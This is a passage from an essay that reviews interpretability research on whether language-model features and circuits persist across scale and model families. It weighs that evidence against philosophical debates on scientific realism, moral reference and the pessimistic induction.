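Several of these differences usually occur together. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that training a probe on several datasets instead of one improved its transfer to new subjects by 23 to 42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models, and by at most about 5 points in GPT-2. The gap could come from newer models having a more general concept of correctness, or from GPT-2's smaller size or lack of instruction tuning. The paper makes no claim about which difference matters.

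Crosscoders can in principle compare releases with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken used them on open models from different developers. They found features that seemed exclusive to one model, including one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model is the successor of the other, and these differences more plausibly come from what the developers chose to train on than from any advance of one model over the other.

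To isolate how each change between generations affects a model's features, a developer would have to train versions of the new model that each keep one old ingredient, such as the tokenizer or the data, and compare their features. That would be expensive, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a major release. The effect of size is easier to isolate because some families, including Pythia, contain models of many sizes trained on the same text with the same tokenizer.

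## Features and algorithms that persist across scale

When a feature disappears, the model may still solve the same problem in the same way using other components. Checking this requires tracing the whole computation instead of a single direction. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia models of several sizes and found that the steps of the computation stayed much the same even though the components carrying them out changed a good deal.

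### The same steps in different heads

In one of the four tasks, the model had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the others, it had to choose "he" or "she" for someone named earlier, make a verb agree with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between a model's components that does the task nearly as well as the whole model. To test a possible circuit for the drink sentence, they ran the model on that sentence but replaced the activations outside the circuit with ones from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. Those activations favour "John", so if the model still ranks "Mary" higher, that result must come mostly from the circuit. They kept the smallest circuit that preserved at least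 80 per cent of the model's performance, and repeated the search at every published checkpoint of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In the 160-million-parameter model, several attention heads changed function during training. After about 4 billion tokens, one became a "name mover", which copies a name from earlier in the text into the prediction, but it abruptly stopped doing this at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing sequences, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that ability late in training, just as a head in a later layer gained it. The model's performance stayed fairly steady throughout. In these cases functions moved between heads, but someone counting components would record the moves as turnover.

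Tigges and colleagues worked out the method for the drink sentence in detail. It has three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads use this to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Name movers copy "Mary", while a further type of head lowers the probability of the repeated "John".

To check whether a model still used a step, they disabled the heads that carried it out and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. They divided this by the fall when they disabled every component that could have affected the same step. The result was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. It stayed stable once the circuit had formed, in every size from 160 million parameters to 2.8 billion. (The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.)

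That is good evidence that the outline of the method persists, but up to half of an effect can come from components outside the description, and those could have changed. The 160-million-parameter model also lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repeated name. The researchers followed the method over time only for this task. They also found circuits for verb agreement, but didn't test whether the steps stayed the same. It is therefore unclear whether the method for agreement was stable while, as Bayazit and colleagues found, many agreement features came and went.

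The timing was similar across sizes as well. Most models developed induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning. On the drink sentences, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are useful most often. If so, the Pythia models would learn these skills on roughly the same schedule because they all train on the same text.

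The study's biggest limitation is its choice of tasks. Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models could do, and every model but the smallest was about equally good at them. A larger model may well use a new method to do something a smaller one can't, and this study couldn't have found it. The researchers acknowledge that harder tasks allow more possible methods.

### Translating between two sizes

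Two models could follow the same steps and still encode their information in unrelated ways. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) compared the encodings directly by running text through the first part of one model, translating its activations into the other model's space, and using the other model to finish the prediction.

The translation is an affine map:

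h_B ≈ h_A P + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations for the same token, P is a table of learned weights, and b is a list of learned constants. For GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, the map turns a list of 768 numbers into a list of 1,024. It can only rotate, stretch and shift the activations, so if it works well, the two models must already arrange their information in similar ways. Chen and colleagues trained a map in each direction to minimise the squared error, with a penalty if translating there and back didn't return the original activations.

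The table gives the average penalty for predicting the next token, so lower is better.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Start in smaller, finish in larger | Start in larger, finish in smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The best case is GPT-2, where text that starts in the small model and finishes in the medium one gets almost exactly the small model's score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the combination. But in the other five cases the combination does worse than the smaller model alone, so the translation must be losing something too. With Gemma, the combination's penalty of 3.28 means it typically gives the right token a probability of about 4 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the smaller model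 and 9 for the larger. The Gemma pair has by far the largest models of the three pairs, so it is the most relevant to scale.

The same maps can transfer tools between models. To use a small model's sparse autoencoder on a larger model, the researchers mapped the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space, applied the autoencoder, and mapped the result back. This worked much less well than an autoencoder trained on the larger model. But using the transferred autoencoder as a starting point for further training reduced the computation needed to reach a high standard by 30 to 50 per cent in the Pythia pair, apparently because many of the features were already close to where they needed to be.

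Probes transferred better. Across eight classification tasks, a probe trained on the smaller Pythia model did about as well on the larger model's translated activations as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Chen and colleagues tested steering with directions that make a Gemma model answer in another language. The translated direction worked about as well as one made for the receiving model for some languages and hardly worked for others, and it tended to work better for languages with more text. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

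They also tested which features transfer by having a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the topic. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it responds to both sentences, as a feature for the last comma in a list does, and semantic if it responds only to the first, as a feature for food does. They compared each feature's estimated contribution to the next word in GPT-2 small with the contribution of its translation in GPT-2 medium. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly.

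A harm feature would count as semantic, so the average success of stitching is weak evidence about whether it would transfer. Bad transfer wouldn't show that the larger model lacked the feature, either. The map learns mainly from common text, and an error on a rare feature adds very little to the total squared error, so the map could translate the feature badly even when both models have it. This may also be why the rarer languages did worse.

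### One dictionary for four families

Chen and colleagues compared only models from the same family, with the same tokenizer. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single dictionary for four models of about a billion parameters from different families: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers lined up the points at which all four had processed the same text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the dictionary entries.

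The shared dictionary accounted for 80.3 per cent of the variation in the models' activations on average, while dictionaries trained separately for each model accounted for 83.1 per cent. The correlation between an entry's strengths in different models was 1.8 times the correlation between the strengths of entries matched across separate dictionaries. Strengths calculated from one model also predicted about 75 per cent of the variation in another model's activations, more than the best affine map between the raw activations did for all twelve ordered pairs of models.

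Some of this agreement is a product of the training method. The loss penalizes failure to reconstruct one model from another's strengths, and for half the training the method chooses the active entries using all four models together. Ognev and colleagues warn that some of their measures may reflect these pressures. An ordinary crosscoder can make shared features look exclusive, but this method has the opposite bias. A feature found only in Qwen3 would help reconstruct only that model, so it would be less likely to get an entry.

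But the training method can't explain everything, because the reconstructions also work on held-out text. One model's activation strengths could predict another's there only if the two varied together. The models also select many of the same entries independently. This is reasonable evidence that much of what these models represent doesn't depend on a particular developer or tokenizer. It is weaker evidence about features found in only one model, which a pessimist cares about most.

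### Numbers that look alike

Features can look the same in many models for a fairly trivial reason. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the lists of numbers with which models initially represent the tokens "0" to "999". Part of the pattern in these lists repeats every two, five or ten steps as the token's value increases. They found this repetition in GPT-2, in much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3, in networks with quite different designs, and in GloVe, an older method that builds word vectors by counting which words occur together.

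Fu and colleagues found the same periodic pattern in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A system could inherit the pattern from these counts without being able to identify which numbers end in 7, so the pattern alone doesn't show that all these systems learned to represent the last digit.

Fu and colleagues prove that a rhythm of ten is necessary for a linear probe to read the last digit, but isn't sufficient. In an artificial example based on one in their proof, a model could represent every number by a single value, the last digit plus the number formed by the digits before it. Then 8 would have the value 8, but so would 17 (7 + 1) and 26 (6 + 2). Numbers ending in 8 would still have a value one higher, on average, than those ending in 7, so the rhythm would be there, but a probe couldn't determine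 the last digit from the value 8.

They then trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on altered versions of the same 10 billion tokens. Each had about 300 million parameters. The rhythm appeared every time, but the probe's accuracy varied greatly. For the table, I converted their scores, which correct for guessing, into plain accuracy. Guessing would give 10 per cent.

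| Training text | Last digit read correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| At most one number in each sequence | about 50% |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 36% |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 10% |

The rhythm needs only the frequencies, but a readable last digit also depends on how numbers occur with words and with each other, and on the network's architecture. An LSTM, an older design, had a stronger rhythm than the transformer, but the probe did no better than guessing at the last digit. Adding residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, mostly fixed this. When the conditions are right, the readable feature is very robust. Fu and colleagues found it in models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters.

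In a further experiment, transformers trained on six-digit addition in base ten learned features for the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. Those trained in base 15 learned features for the remainder on division by 3, 5 or 15. Models trained on ordinary text barely represent the remainder on division by 3.

Every whole number has a remainder when divided by 3, whichever base people write it in. The base-ten and base-15 features therefore both track real properties of numbers, but the notation determines which properties the models learn. Ordinary language models agree partly because people count in tens. We can't infer from a feature's absence that the property is unreal, or from its presence in every model that any intelligent system would need it.

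### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues made the boldest claim about persistence. They proposed that as networks grow and train on more data, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If so, representations should change less from one model to the next as models improve, and those that remain should reflect something about the world.

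*Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an essay on this debate, explains the theoretical argument. Some training methods place two things close together if they occur together much more often than chance would predict. Guitars are often on stages, so the two appear together in photographs of concerts and in captions about them. If photographs and captions both preserved all the relevant information about the world, a network trained on either would learn the same pattern of distances. That condition is unlikely to hold, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph.

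The main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images on Wikipedia. For each image, Huh and colleagues found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many items the two lists of ten shared. The lists overlapped more when the language model was better.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with much larger collections. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 image-caption pairs, but 0.8 per cent in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because there is only one other car. In a large one, its nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

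Finding the same ten neighbours among 15 million is much harder than finding them among a thousand, and 0.8 per cent is still far above chance. But pairs of language models, and pairs of vision models, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent of their neighbours in the larger collections, so the harder test alone doesn't explain the gap between images and text.

Short captions are only part of that explanation. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for a standard set of photographs. Agreement between language and vision models improved with caption length but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the whole ordering of distances, it remained at 51 to 58 per cent of the level that vision models reach with each other.

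Agreement on broad categories did persist. When the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the score barely changed as the collection grew. Ten items out of 1,024 are also about 1 per cent, so the original study was measuring this coarse agreement.

It is less certain that better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, though better at science questions, mathematics and logic, agreed with the vision model less than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. They used only one family of vision models, so improving both kinds of model together might still increase agreement.

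*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) also re-examined the measurements. Some similarity scores rise when models have more dimensions, even if their representations are unrelated. As *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* describes, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which items went together, recalculated the scores many times, and used the results to estimate how much agreement would arise by chance. After this correction, the evidence for convergence in the overall arrangement largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues think the remaining agreement is the same coarse agreement, since Gröger and colleagues also used small collections.

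Vision and language models seem to group the same things together as cars, but to represent the relations among those cars differently. This shared grouping is a real form of persistence, but it may be too coarse to help with moral concepts. Two models could both classify murder and killing in self-defence as violent deaths, yet represent the difference between them in completely different ways.

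### Shared training or a shared world?

Models could agree this much without discovering the structure of reality. People photograph and write about human-scale things that interest them, so vision and language models both learn from people's choices. Large training sets also overlap, and most come from the internet. The networks have similar designs and training methods, which may favour similar solutions. We should therefore expect some of the same features to keep appearing even if they only reflect human habits.

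More varied data would help, but a sceptic could reply that satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments that people designed, and record places and bodies that people chose to examine. Even a model trained on everything humans have recorded would be learning about the world through human choices about what to record and how.

The best reply is that shared data and tracking are often two parts of one explanation. Two models may both associate avalanches with burial because they were trained on similar reports, but the reports mention burial because avalanches bury people. Shared data explains why the models learned the same pattern, but not why the pattern is in the data. Human selection also doesn't make a pattern false. A model trained on the pictures of someone who only photographs dogs will get a very narrow view of the world, but the pictures still show real dogs.

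This reply works well for avalanches, where we know independently what caused the reports, but badly for the chemistry books of the 1780s, where the pattern came from their writers' beliefs about caloric. Persistence across models trained on similar text is therefore strong evidence that a feature tracks something stable in the text, but whether it also tracks what the text is about depends on how the text came to be written.

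Several kinds of experiment could help to separate the explanations:

- **Change the writers.** Researchers could train models on texts from societies that had little contact with one another. A feature that appeared in all of them would be less likely to reflect one society's habits, although it might still reflect a bias that all humans have.
- **Break one pattern in the data.** Fu and colleagues did this by swapping numbers between sequences. For harm, researchers could separate descriptions of injuries from the condemnation that usually accompanies them, by moving the condemnation to unrelated passages. If the harm feature still formed, it would not depend on condemnation occurring near injuries.
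- **Change the network.** The LSTM experiment shows that this can make a difference even when the training text stays the same. A feature that survives large changes in design is less likely to be a side effect of the design.
- **Use records that nobody chose individually.** A fixed camera that takes a picture every minute captures events whether or not anyone finds them interesting. People still decide where to put it, but they no longer choose each picture.
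- **Plant a falsehood.** Researchers could add thousands of consistent articles about an invented substance to the training text of several models. If the models all developed a feature for it, the researchers would have a known case of persistence without a real object, and could check whether their tests for tracking gave the right answer.

These controls would be easier to apply to harm than to wrongness. A camera can record a boy being pushed off a swing and getting hurt, so a model trained on images could provide some evidence about injury that doesn't depend on anyone's description. But the images don't show that pushing him was wrong, so somebody would have to label them to train a vision model to recognise wrong actions, and the labels would reintroduce the human judgements that the control was supposed to remove.

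## Whether a replaced feature tracked anything real

The pessimist's third premise is that the features models dropped had tracked nothing real, but a feature's disappearance doesn't establish this. The larger model may have replaced a poor proxy for a real property, but it may also have split a broad property into narrower ones or found another way to encode the same property.

A proxy agrees with the real property only on familiar data. In crime reports, a feature for violent words would be a good guide to whether anyone got hurt, but it would also respond to a review saying that a comedian "killed" and the audience "screamed". This case supports the pessimist, because the feature succeeded without tracking harm.

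A coarse feature tracks something real in too little detail. Votsis's *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* gives several examples from the history of science. Physicists split the old concept of mass into rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and relativistic mass, which isn't. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and Moon as planets because both move against the background of the stars, and later astronomers divided these bodies into planets, satellites and stars. The ancient concept tracked something real, but it was also partly a proxy, since moving across the sky is an imperfect sign of orbiting a star, and it led the ancients to leave out the Earth. A feature could likewise be both coarse and partly a proxy.

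A change of encoding needn't involve any mistake. In *Cosmology as Representation*, Profumo (2026) points out that quantum theory has several formulations that use very different mathematics but that physicists treat as equivalent. Switching from one to another doesn't show that the first described nothing. Profumo proposes that the most secure content of cosmology is whatever stays the same across all the descriptions that fit the observations. For a feature, the counterpart would be the set of passages it distinguishes from others, whichever directions encode the distinction.

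Votsis also doubts that features can be empty the way "caloric" is. He argues that features are measurable by definition but can still mistarget, meaning that they measure something other than what researchers intended. He is mainly discussing variables that engineers select or extract from data, so his argument needs care when applied to directions inside a language model. Being able to compute a direction's score doesn't show that the score corresponds to anything outside the network. Still, mistargeting fits the weaker version of the third premise, on which the old features tracked something other than what researchers had named them after.

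### Violent words or injuries

Suppose researchers find a feature in a small model and label it "harm". A larger model lacks this feature but has one that responds only to injuries somebody inflicted. Did the small model's feature respond to violent words, or to injuries in general?

The researchers can't tell from familiar data whether a replaced feature tracked anything real. In the news reports they have been using, the words are violent when somebody inflicts an injury and mild when nobody gets hurt. A feature for violent words would therefore respond to the same reports as a feature for injuries.

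So the researchers write 600 new sentences, 100 for each combination of three kinds of event (an inflicted injury, an accidental injury and no injury) and two kinds of wording (violent and mild). "She stirred a little powder into his tea each night until he could no longer stand" describes an inflicted injury in mild words. They then score separately how well the feature tracks whether anybody is injured and whether somebody inflicted the injury.

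The table shows what they would find if each feature detected its own property 96 per cent of the time in every group. All the numbers are invented.

| What the feature detects | Familiar reports | New sentences: is anybody injured? | New sentences: did somebody inflict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent words | 96% | 50% | 50% |
| Any injury | 96% | 96% | 65% |
| Inflicted injury | 96% | 65% | 96% |

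The feature in the middle row correctly classifies 96 sentences in each of the four groups without accidents but only 4 in each of the two groups with them, for a total of 392 out of 600, or 65 per cent. The feature for violent words correctly classifies 96 sentences in each of three groups and 4 in each of the other three, for a total of 300.

A researcher who treated the larger model's feature as the standard would look only at the last column. They would see that the old feature's score had fallen from 96 per cent to 50 or 65, and might take either result as proof that it had never tracked harm. The middle column distinguishes the two explanations, because the coarse feature still scores 96 per cent there.

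The kinds of mistake are informative too. Both old features would respond to half of the sentences in which nobody inflicts an injury, but the coarse feature would miss only 4 per cent of the inflicted injuries, while the feature for violent words would miss half. Nearly all of the coarse feature's false alarms would be accidents, so a researcher who had never thought of the label "any injury" could work it out from the mistakes.

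The feature for violent words would also score 96 per cent if the question were whether a sentence contains violent words, which is a real property of sentences. So a high score on some question or other can't show that a feature is a coarse version of its successor. That depends on how the old property relates to the new one. Every inflicted injury is an injury, so the larger model's feature picks out part of what the coarse feature picked out. The feature for violent words isn't related to its successor in this way, because both violent and mild words appear whether or not the sentence describes an injury.

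If the larger model had only changed the encoding, the old and new features would have the same scores in every column. Truth directions that reverse when a statement contains "not" behave like the proxy, because they do well only on the kind of statement researchers used to find them.

This method would be much harder to apply to wrongness, because people often disagree about cases where the usual signs of wrongness may be misleading, such as a lie that protects someone.

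### What regulates a word

Whether an old feature tracked anything real also depends on what determines a term's reference. On one theory, a term refers to whatever fits the description people associate with it, so when a theory is revised, its old terms may turn out to refer to nothing. If nothing fits the description of an indestructible heat fluid, "caloric" refers to nothing. Similarly, if harm is by definition an injury that somebody inflicts, a feature that also responds to avalanches doesn't fit the label "harm".

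On a causal theory, a term refers to whatever has the right kind of influence on how people use it, so people can be wrong about a thing and still be talking about it. Boyd (1988) applies this theory to moral terms in *How to Be a Moral Realist*. Roughly, he holds that a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property, which then "regulates" the term's use. Newtonians referred to mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time, and biologists before Darwin referred to species even though religious beliefs had given them a false idea of what a species is.

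Boyd needs a property that could regulate the word "good" in this way. He suggests a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, along with whatever holds the cluster together. These goods tend to support one another, as the aspects of health do. "Healthy" has no strict definition either, and medical research can show that we were wrong about what belongs to health. Boyd thinks people similarly learned something about goodness from the first democracies, and that this helped them see how wrong slavery was.

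Boyd considers the objection that moral language has often served the powerful. In the sixteenth century, people spoke of the divine right of kings, and the well-being of kings seems to have regulated that use of "right" better than anybody else's did. Boyd agrees about where the doctrine came from, but argues that it could only have been useful to kings if talk of rights was usually connected to the needs of ordinary people. He claims only to have shown that moral realism is plausible, not to have proved it.

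If Boyd is right, an older model's feature for goodness and a newer one's could differ considerably and still track the same property. But human well-being can affect a language model's features only indirectly. It influences what people call good and therefore what they write, and training then fits the feature to the writing. Training makes the model better at predicting text, including the errors in it. A model trained on sixteenth-century books would get better at predicting when their writers would mention the divine right of kings without getting any closer to the truth about rights. The tendency towards truth that Boyd requires would have to come from progress in people's moral thinking, which later models would learn from later writing.

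### An objection from Mars

Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, argue that Boyd's theory fails even for people. They ask us to imagine that, after ideal reflection, humans would all accept a moral theory that judges actions by their consequences, while Martians would accept one based on duties. Both use "good" and "right" to decide what to do, and each can translate the other's moral vocabulary.

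Different properties regulate the two vocabularies, so on Boyd's theory they refer to different things. Similarly, "water" would refer to something different on a planet where the liquid in the lakes looked like ours but had a different chemical composition. On this theory, if a human said that it was right to break a promise to help more people and a Martian said that it was not, they wouldn't be contradicting each other. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because the two would regard themselves as disagreeing and would start to argue. They add that the problem probably arises on Earth too. Putnam described a colleague who thought all government spending on welfare morally impermissible, and if the two men's standards differed deeply enough, Boyd's theory would imply that they weren't contradicting each other either.

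*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) suggests a possible reason for the difference between "water" and "good". We defer to chemists about what water is, but we don't think we should defer to scientists about what goodness is. We change our minds about goodness by changing our moral theory.

Väyrynen defends Boyd in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, which discusses a very similar thought experiment. Väyrynen stresses that, on Boyd's theory, a property's causal influence on how people use a term fixes the term's reference only if that use also tends to become more accurate about the property. If the two communities' views would converge with further reasoning, Boyd can say that they were referring to one property all along. If their views would never converge, and bias or chance isn't to blame, at least one community must have started with beliefs that were too far from the truth, be using unreliable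 methods, or be using "good" for some other purpose. Väyrynen argues that it is then no longer obvious that they are talking about the same thing.

The reply is weakest when the views never converge. Horgan and Timmons would probably say that the human and the Martian still disagree, however long they argue, and many readers will share that intuition. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) concludes that extending the causal theory to moral terms "has proven difficult". So finding out what regulates a moral feature might not settle whether the feature tracks goodness.

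Even a successful causal theory of reference might not help the realist much. *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (Stanford, 2003) discusses the suggestion that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, because the field does what the ether was supposed to do. Realists wanted to show that we can trust successful theories. But if a term can refer even when the theory around it is mostly wrong, successful reference gives us no reason to trust the theory. Likewise, if we say that an old feature tracked harm despite misclassifying half the sentences, we can say that a present feature tracks harm too, but we still won't know whether it will classify the next sentence correctly.

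A more careful approach is to judge reference one use at a time, as the philosopher Philip Kitcher does. Stanford describes how Kitcher treats Joseph Priestley, the eighteenth-century chemist who called oxygen "dephlogisticated air". On Kitcher's account, Priestley referred to oxygen when he used the term for the gas that made his breathing feel light and easy, but to nothing when he relied on the idea of a substance that burning things give off. A feature might similarly track injury in news reports but only violent words in film reviews. Whether it tracked harm would then have no single answer, so researchers should report its accuracy for each kind of text.

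### The parts that worked

Selective realists accept that many successful theories were false as wholes. They believe only the parts that produced the success and expect those parts to survive. Vickers (2016), in *Understanding the selective realist defence against the PMI*, calls these parts "working posits" and the rest "idle posits". Kitcher defends a version of this view in which the parts that made discarded theories successful were true.

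Stathis Psillos applies a similar idea to reference. He holds that a term refers to a thing only if the thing satisfies the term's "core causal description", meaning the properties it needs to play the role the theory gives it. "Phlogiston" refers to nothing, because burning things don't release any such substance. "Ether", according to Psillos, refers to the electromagnetic field, because the field carries light waves. Physicists were wrong to think the ether was a mechanical material, but he doesn't count that belief as part of the core description.

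John Worrall's structural realism is a more modest version of realism. It holds that theories are right about structure, meaning the relations their equations describe, even when they are wrong about what stands in those relations. Votsis gives the example of caloric theory. Modern physicists agree with the caloric theorists that heating a body raises its internal pressure and so makes it expand, but they attribute the pressure to particles of ordinary matter hitting the body's boundaries, not to caloric. Something similar may have happened in the Pythia models that kept the same steps for completing a sentence while different attention heads carried them out.

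Stanford objects that selective realists use hindsight to choose which parts of a past theory to believe. Psillos can leave the mechanical material out of the ether's core description because he knows that later physicists did without it. Maxwell knew the theory as well as anyone, and he denied that light could travel without a material medium, so a selective realist who relied on his judgement would have believed a part that physicists later abandoned. If the best scientists of the time couldn't identify the parts responsible for their theory's success, we have little reason to trust our own judgement about present theories. Stanford therefore wants "prospectively applicable" criteria, which people could have used before they knew what would survive.

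Votsis (2011), in *The Prospective Stance in Realism*, accepts the demand. He thinks realists were wrong to rely on scientists' opinions and to treat survival as the main evidence of truth. He instead starts from a prediction that observations have confirmed and looks for the least we need to assume to derive it. He thinks this will be some equations, with just enough interpretation to connect them to measurements. In quantum mechanics, we would keep the Schrödinger equation, which helps to predict that particles can tunnel through barriers, an effect that flash memory depends on. We would leave out competing interpretations of the equation, such as many-worlds.

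The method doesn't depend on later theories, so it meets the objection in principle. But Votsis calls it a "monumental" task to find out exactly how much interpretation quantum mechanics needs. Peters, in *What Elements of Successful Scientific Theories Are the Correct Targets*, also wants criteria that work in advance, but argues that they should explain a theory's overall success as well as individual derivations. He proposes looking for the elements that unify the theory. An assumption could then be essential even if it contributes only a little to each of many predictions.

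### A prediction made in advance

With a network, researchers can find the working parts by deleting features instead of asking anybody. This allows a test of selective realism that doesn't rely on hindsight:

1. Find the features of a small model, delete them one at a time, and measure how much the penalty rises on text from outside the training set.
2. List the features with the largest effects as working. For each one, find an idle feature that is active about as often but has little effect, since common features tend to persist anyway.
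3. Publish both lists, with the prediction that the working features will persist more often, before anybody examines the larger model.
4. Look for every listed feature in the larger model, and delete the ones that turn up to see whether the larger model uses them.

The researchers would also have to allow for how unreliable dictionaries are. Suppose they find 75 per cent of the working features and 45 per cent of the idle ones in the larger model, which looks like a clear success for selective realism. But suppose that when they retrain the dictionary on the small model, they recover only 90 per cent of the working features and 60 per cent of the idle ones. If dictionary unreliability and real differences between the models cause mismatches independently, the corrected survival rates are 0.75 / 0.90, or 83 per cent, and 0.45 / 0.60, or 75 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 30 percentage points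 to about 8. This is a realistic worry, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that matter least to GPT-2's predictions are also the ones that vary most between dictionaries.

It is unclear whether anyone has run the whole test, but several experiments contain parts of it. Chen and colleagues, for example, compared features in GPT-2 small and medium, but they sorted the features into structural and semantic, not by how much the small model depended on them.

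Bayazit and colleagues' study of verb agreement comes closer in one respect, because they ranked features by the effect of deleting them. They followed one model during training, so their results aren't evidence about size, but they do allow a rough test. Suppose a selective realist had predicted that the ten most important features at 4 billion tokens would all still matter at the end of training. The prediction would have been wrong for about four of them, or three if the detector for regular plurals survived under another entry. So a feature's importance at one stage is an imperfect guide to its importance later, at least when the first stage is so early in training.

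A full test would still have two weaknesses. The first is that deletion shows what a model depends on, which may be more than the task requires. Deleting the material ether from Maxwell's thinking might have made some of his reasoning fail, but later physicists managed without the ether. If the small model did just as well after being retrained without a feature, researchers would take that feature off the working list.

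The second weakness is that the test measures survival, and a feature can survive without tracking the property researchers named it after, as the caloric feature would in models trained on the chemistry books of the 1780s. So researchers should also test the surviving features on new sentences where the likely proxies appear without the real property, or the property without the proxies. A detector for violent words could be a working feature in every model and still classify only 300 of the 600 sentences correctly.

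## Whether past turnover predicts future turnover

Suppose researchers studied ten past models, identified each model's useful features by deleting features one at a time, and found that 30 per cent of the useful ones were missing from the model's successor. They might conclude that today's models will also lose about 30 per cent of their useful features. If many of the lost features had tracked nothing real, they might conclude that many of today's useful features don't either. Both conclusions extend a rate from observed cases to unobserved ones. Philosophers have objected to this step in arguments about scientific theories, and most of their objections can be adapted to features.

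### Counting losses

*On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies* (Saatsi, 2005) discusses an example from the philosopher Marc Lange. A company's board has ten members, and its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. Nine of the ten may have been there all along, while a long series of people came and went in the tenth seat. A new member who concluded from the 240 changes that most of the board would be gone within a year would be making a mistake that Lange calls the turnover fallacy.

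A count of lost features can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer releases 20 models with 10,000 useful features each, of which 9,000 are the same in every model and 1,000 are replaced each time. The whole series has had 29,000 features, and 19,000 of them (66 per cent) have disappeared. But each new model kept 90 per cent of the previous model's features, and the next will probably do the same.

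Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, notices a related ambiguity. If a third of scientific fields have each replaced their theory once, only a quarter of all the theories ever accepted have been refuted. It isn't obvious whether to project the share of fields or the share of theories. For features, the more useful figure is the share of a model's features that its successor lost, reported separately for each kind of feature.

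Saatsi replies to Lange that Laudan's argument is about whether success is a reliable sign of truth, not a forecast that theories will be replaced. A theory can be false even if nobody ever replaces it. A pessimist who claims only that present features don't track what they seem to track can give the same reply, since all 9,000 of the stable features could be proxies. But Lange's warning applies fully to anyone who predicts that the next model will lose or restructure its moral features, because that is a forecast about turnover.

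### Base rates

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, raises an objection that a medical test can illustrate. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, imagine a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Most people guess that a positive result makes illness very likely because they forget the base rate, which is how common the disease is, and even doctors make this mistake.

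We can treat a feature's usefulness as a medical test, and its tracking of a real property as the disease being tested for. Suppose that 95 per cent of the features that track a real property are useful to their model, and so are 10 per cent of the features that don't. The table applies these rates to 1,000 candidate features.

| Candidates that track | Useful and tracking | Useful but not tracking | Share of useful features that don't track |
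|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |

The test is equally good in both rows, but in the top row it is wrong about nearly half of the features that pass. A long list of useful features that tracked nothing may therefore show only that few candidates tracked anything. With this test, Laudan's ratio of six failures to one success would arise if 1.7 per cent of candidates tracked anything. A realist can accept that the proportion was once that low and say that it has since risen.

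But the same list could come from a bad test. If half the candidates track, and 90 per cent of the others are useful anyway, then 450 of the 925 useful features don't track, which is 49 per cent, as in the top row. We can't tell from a list of failures which situation we are in.

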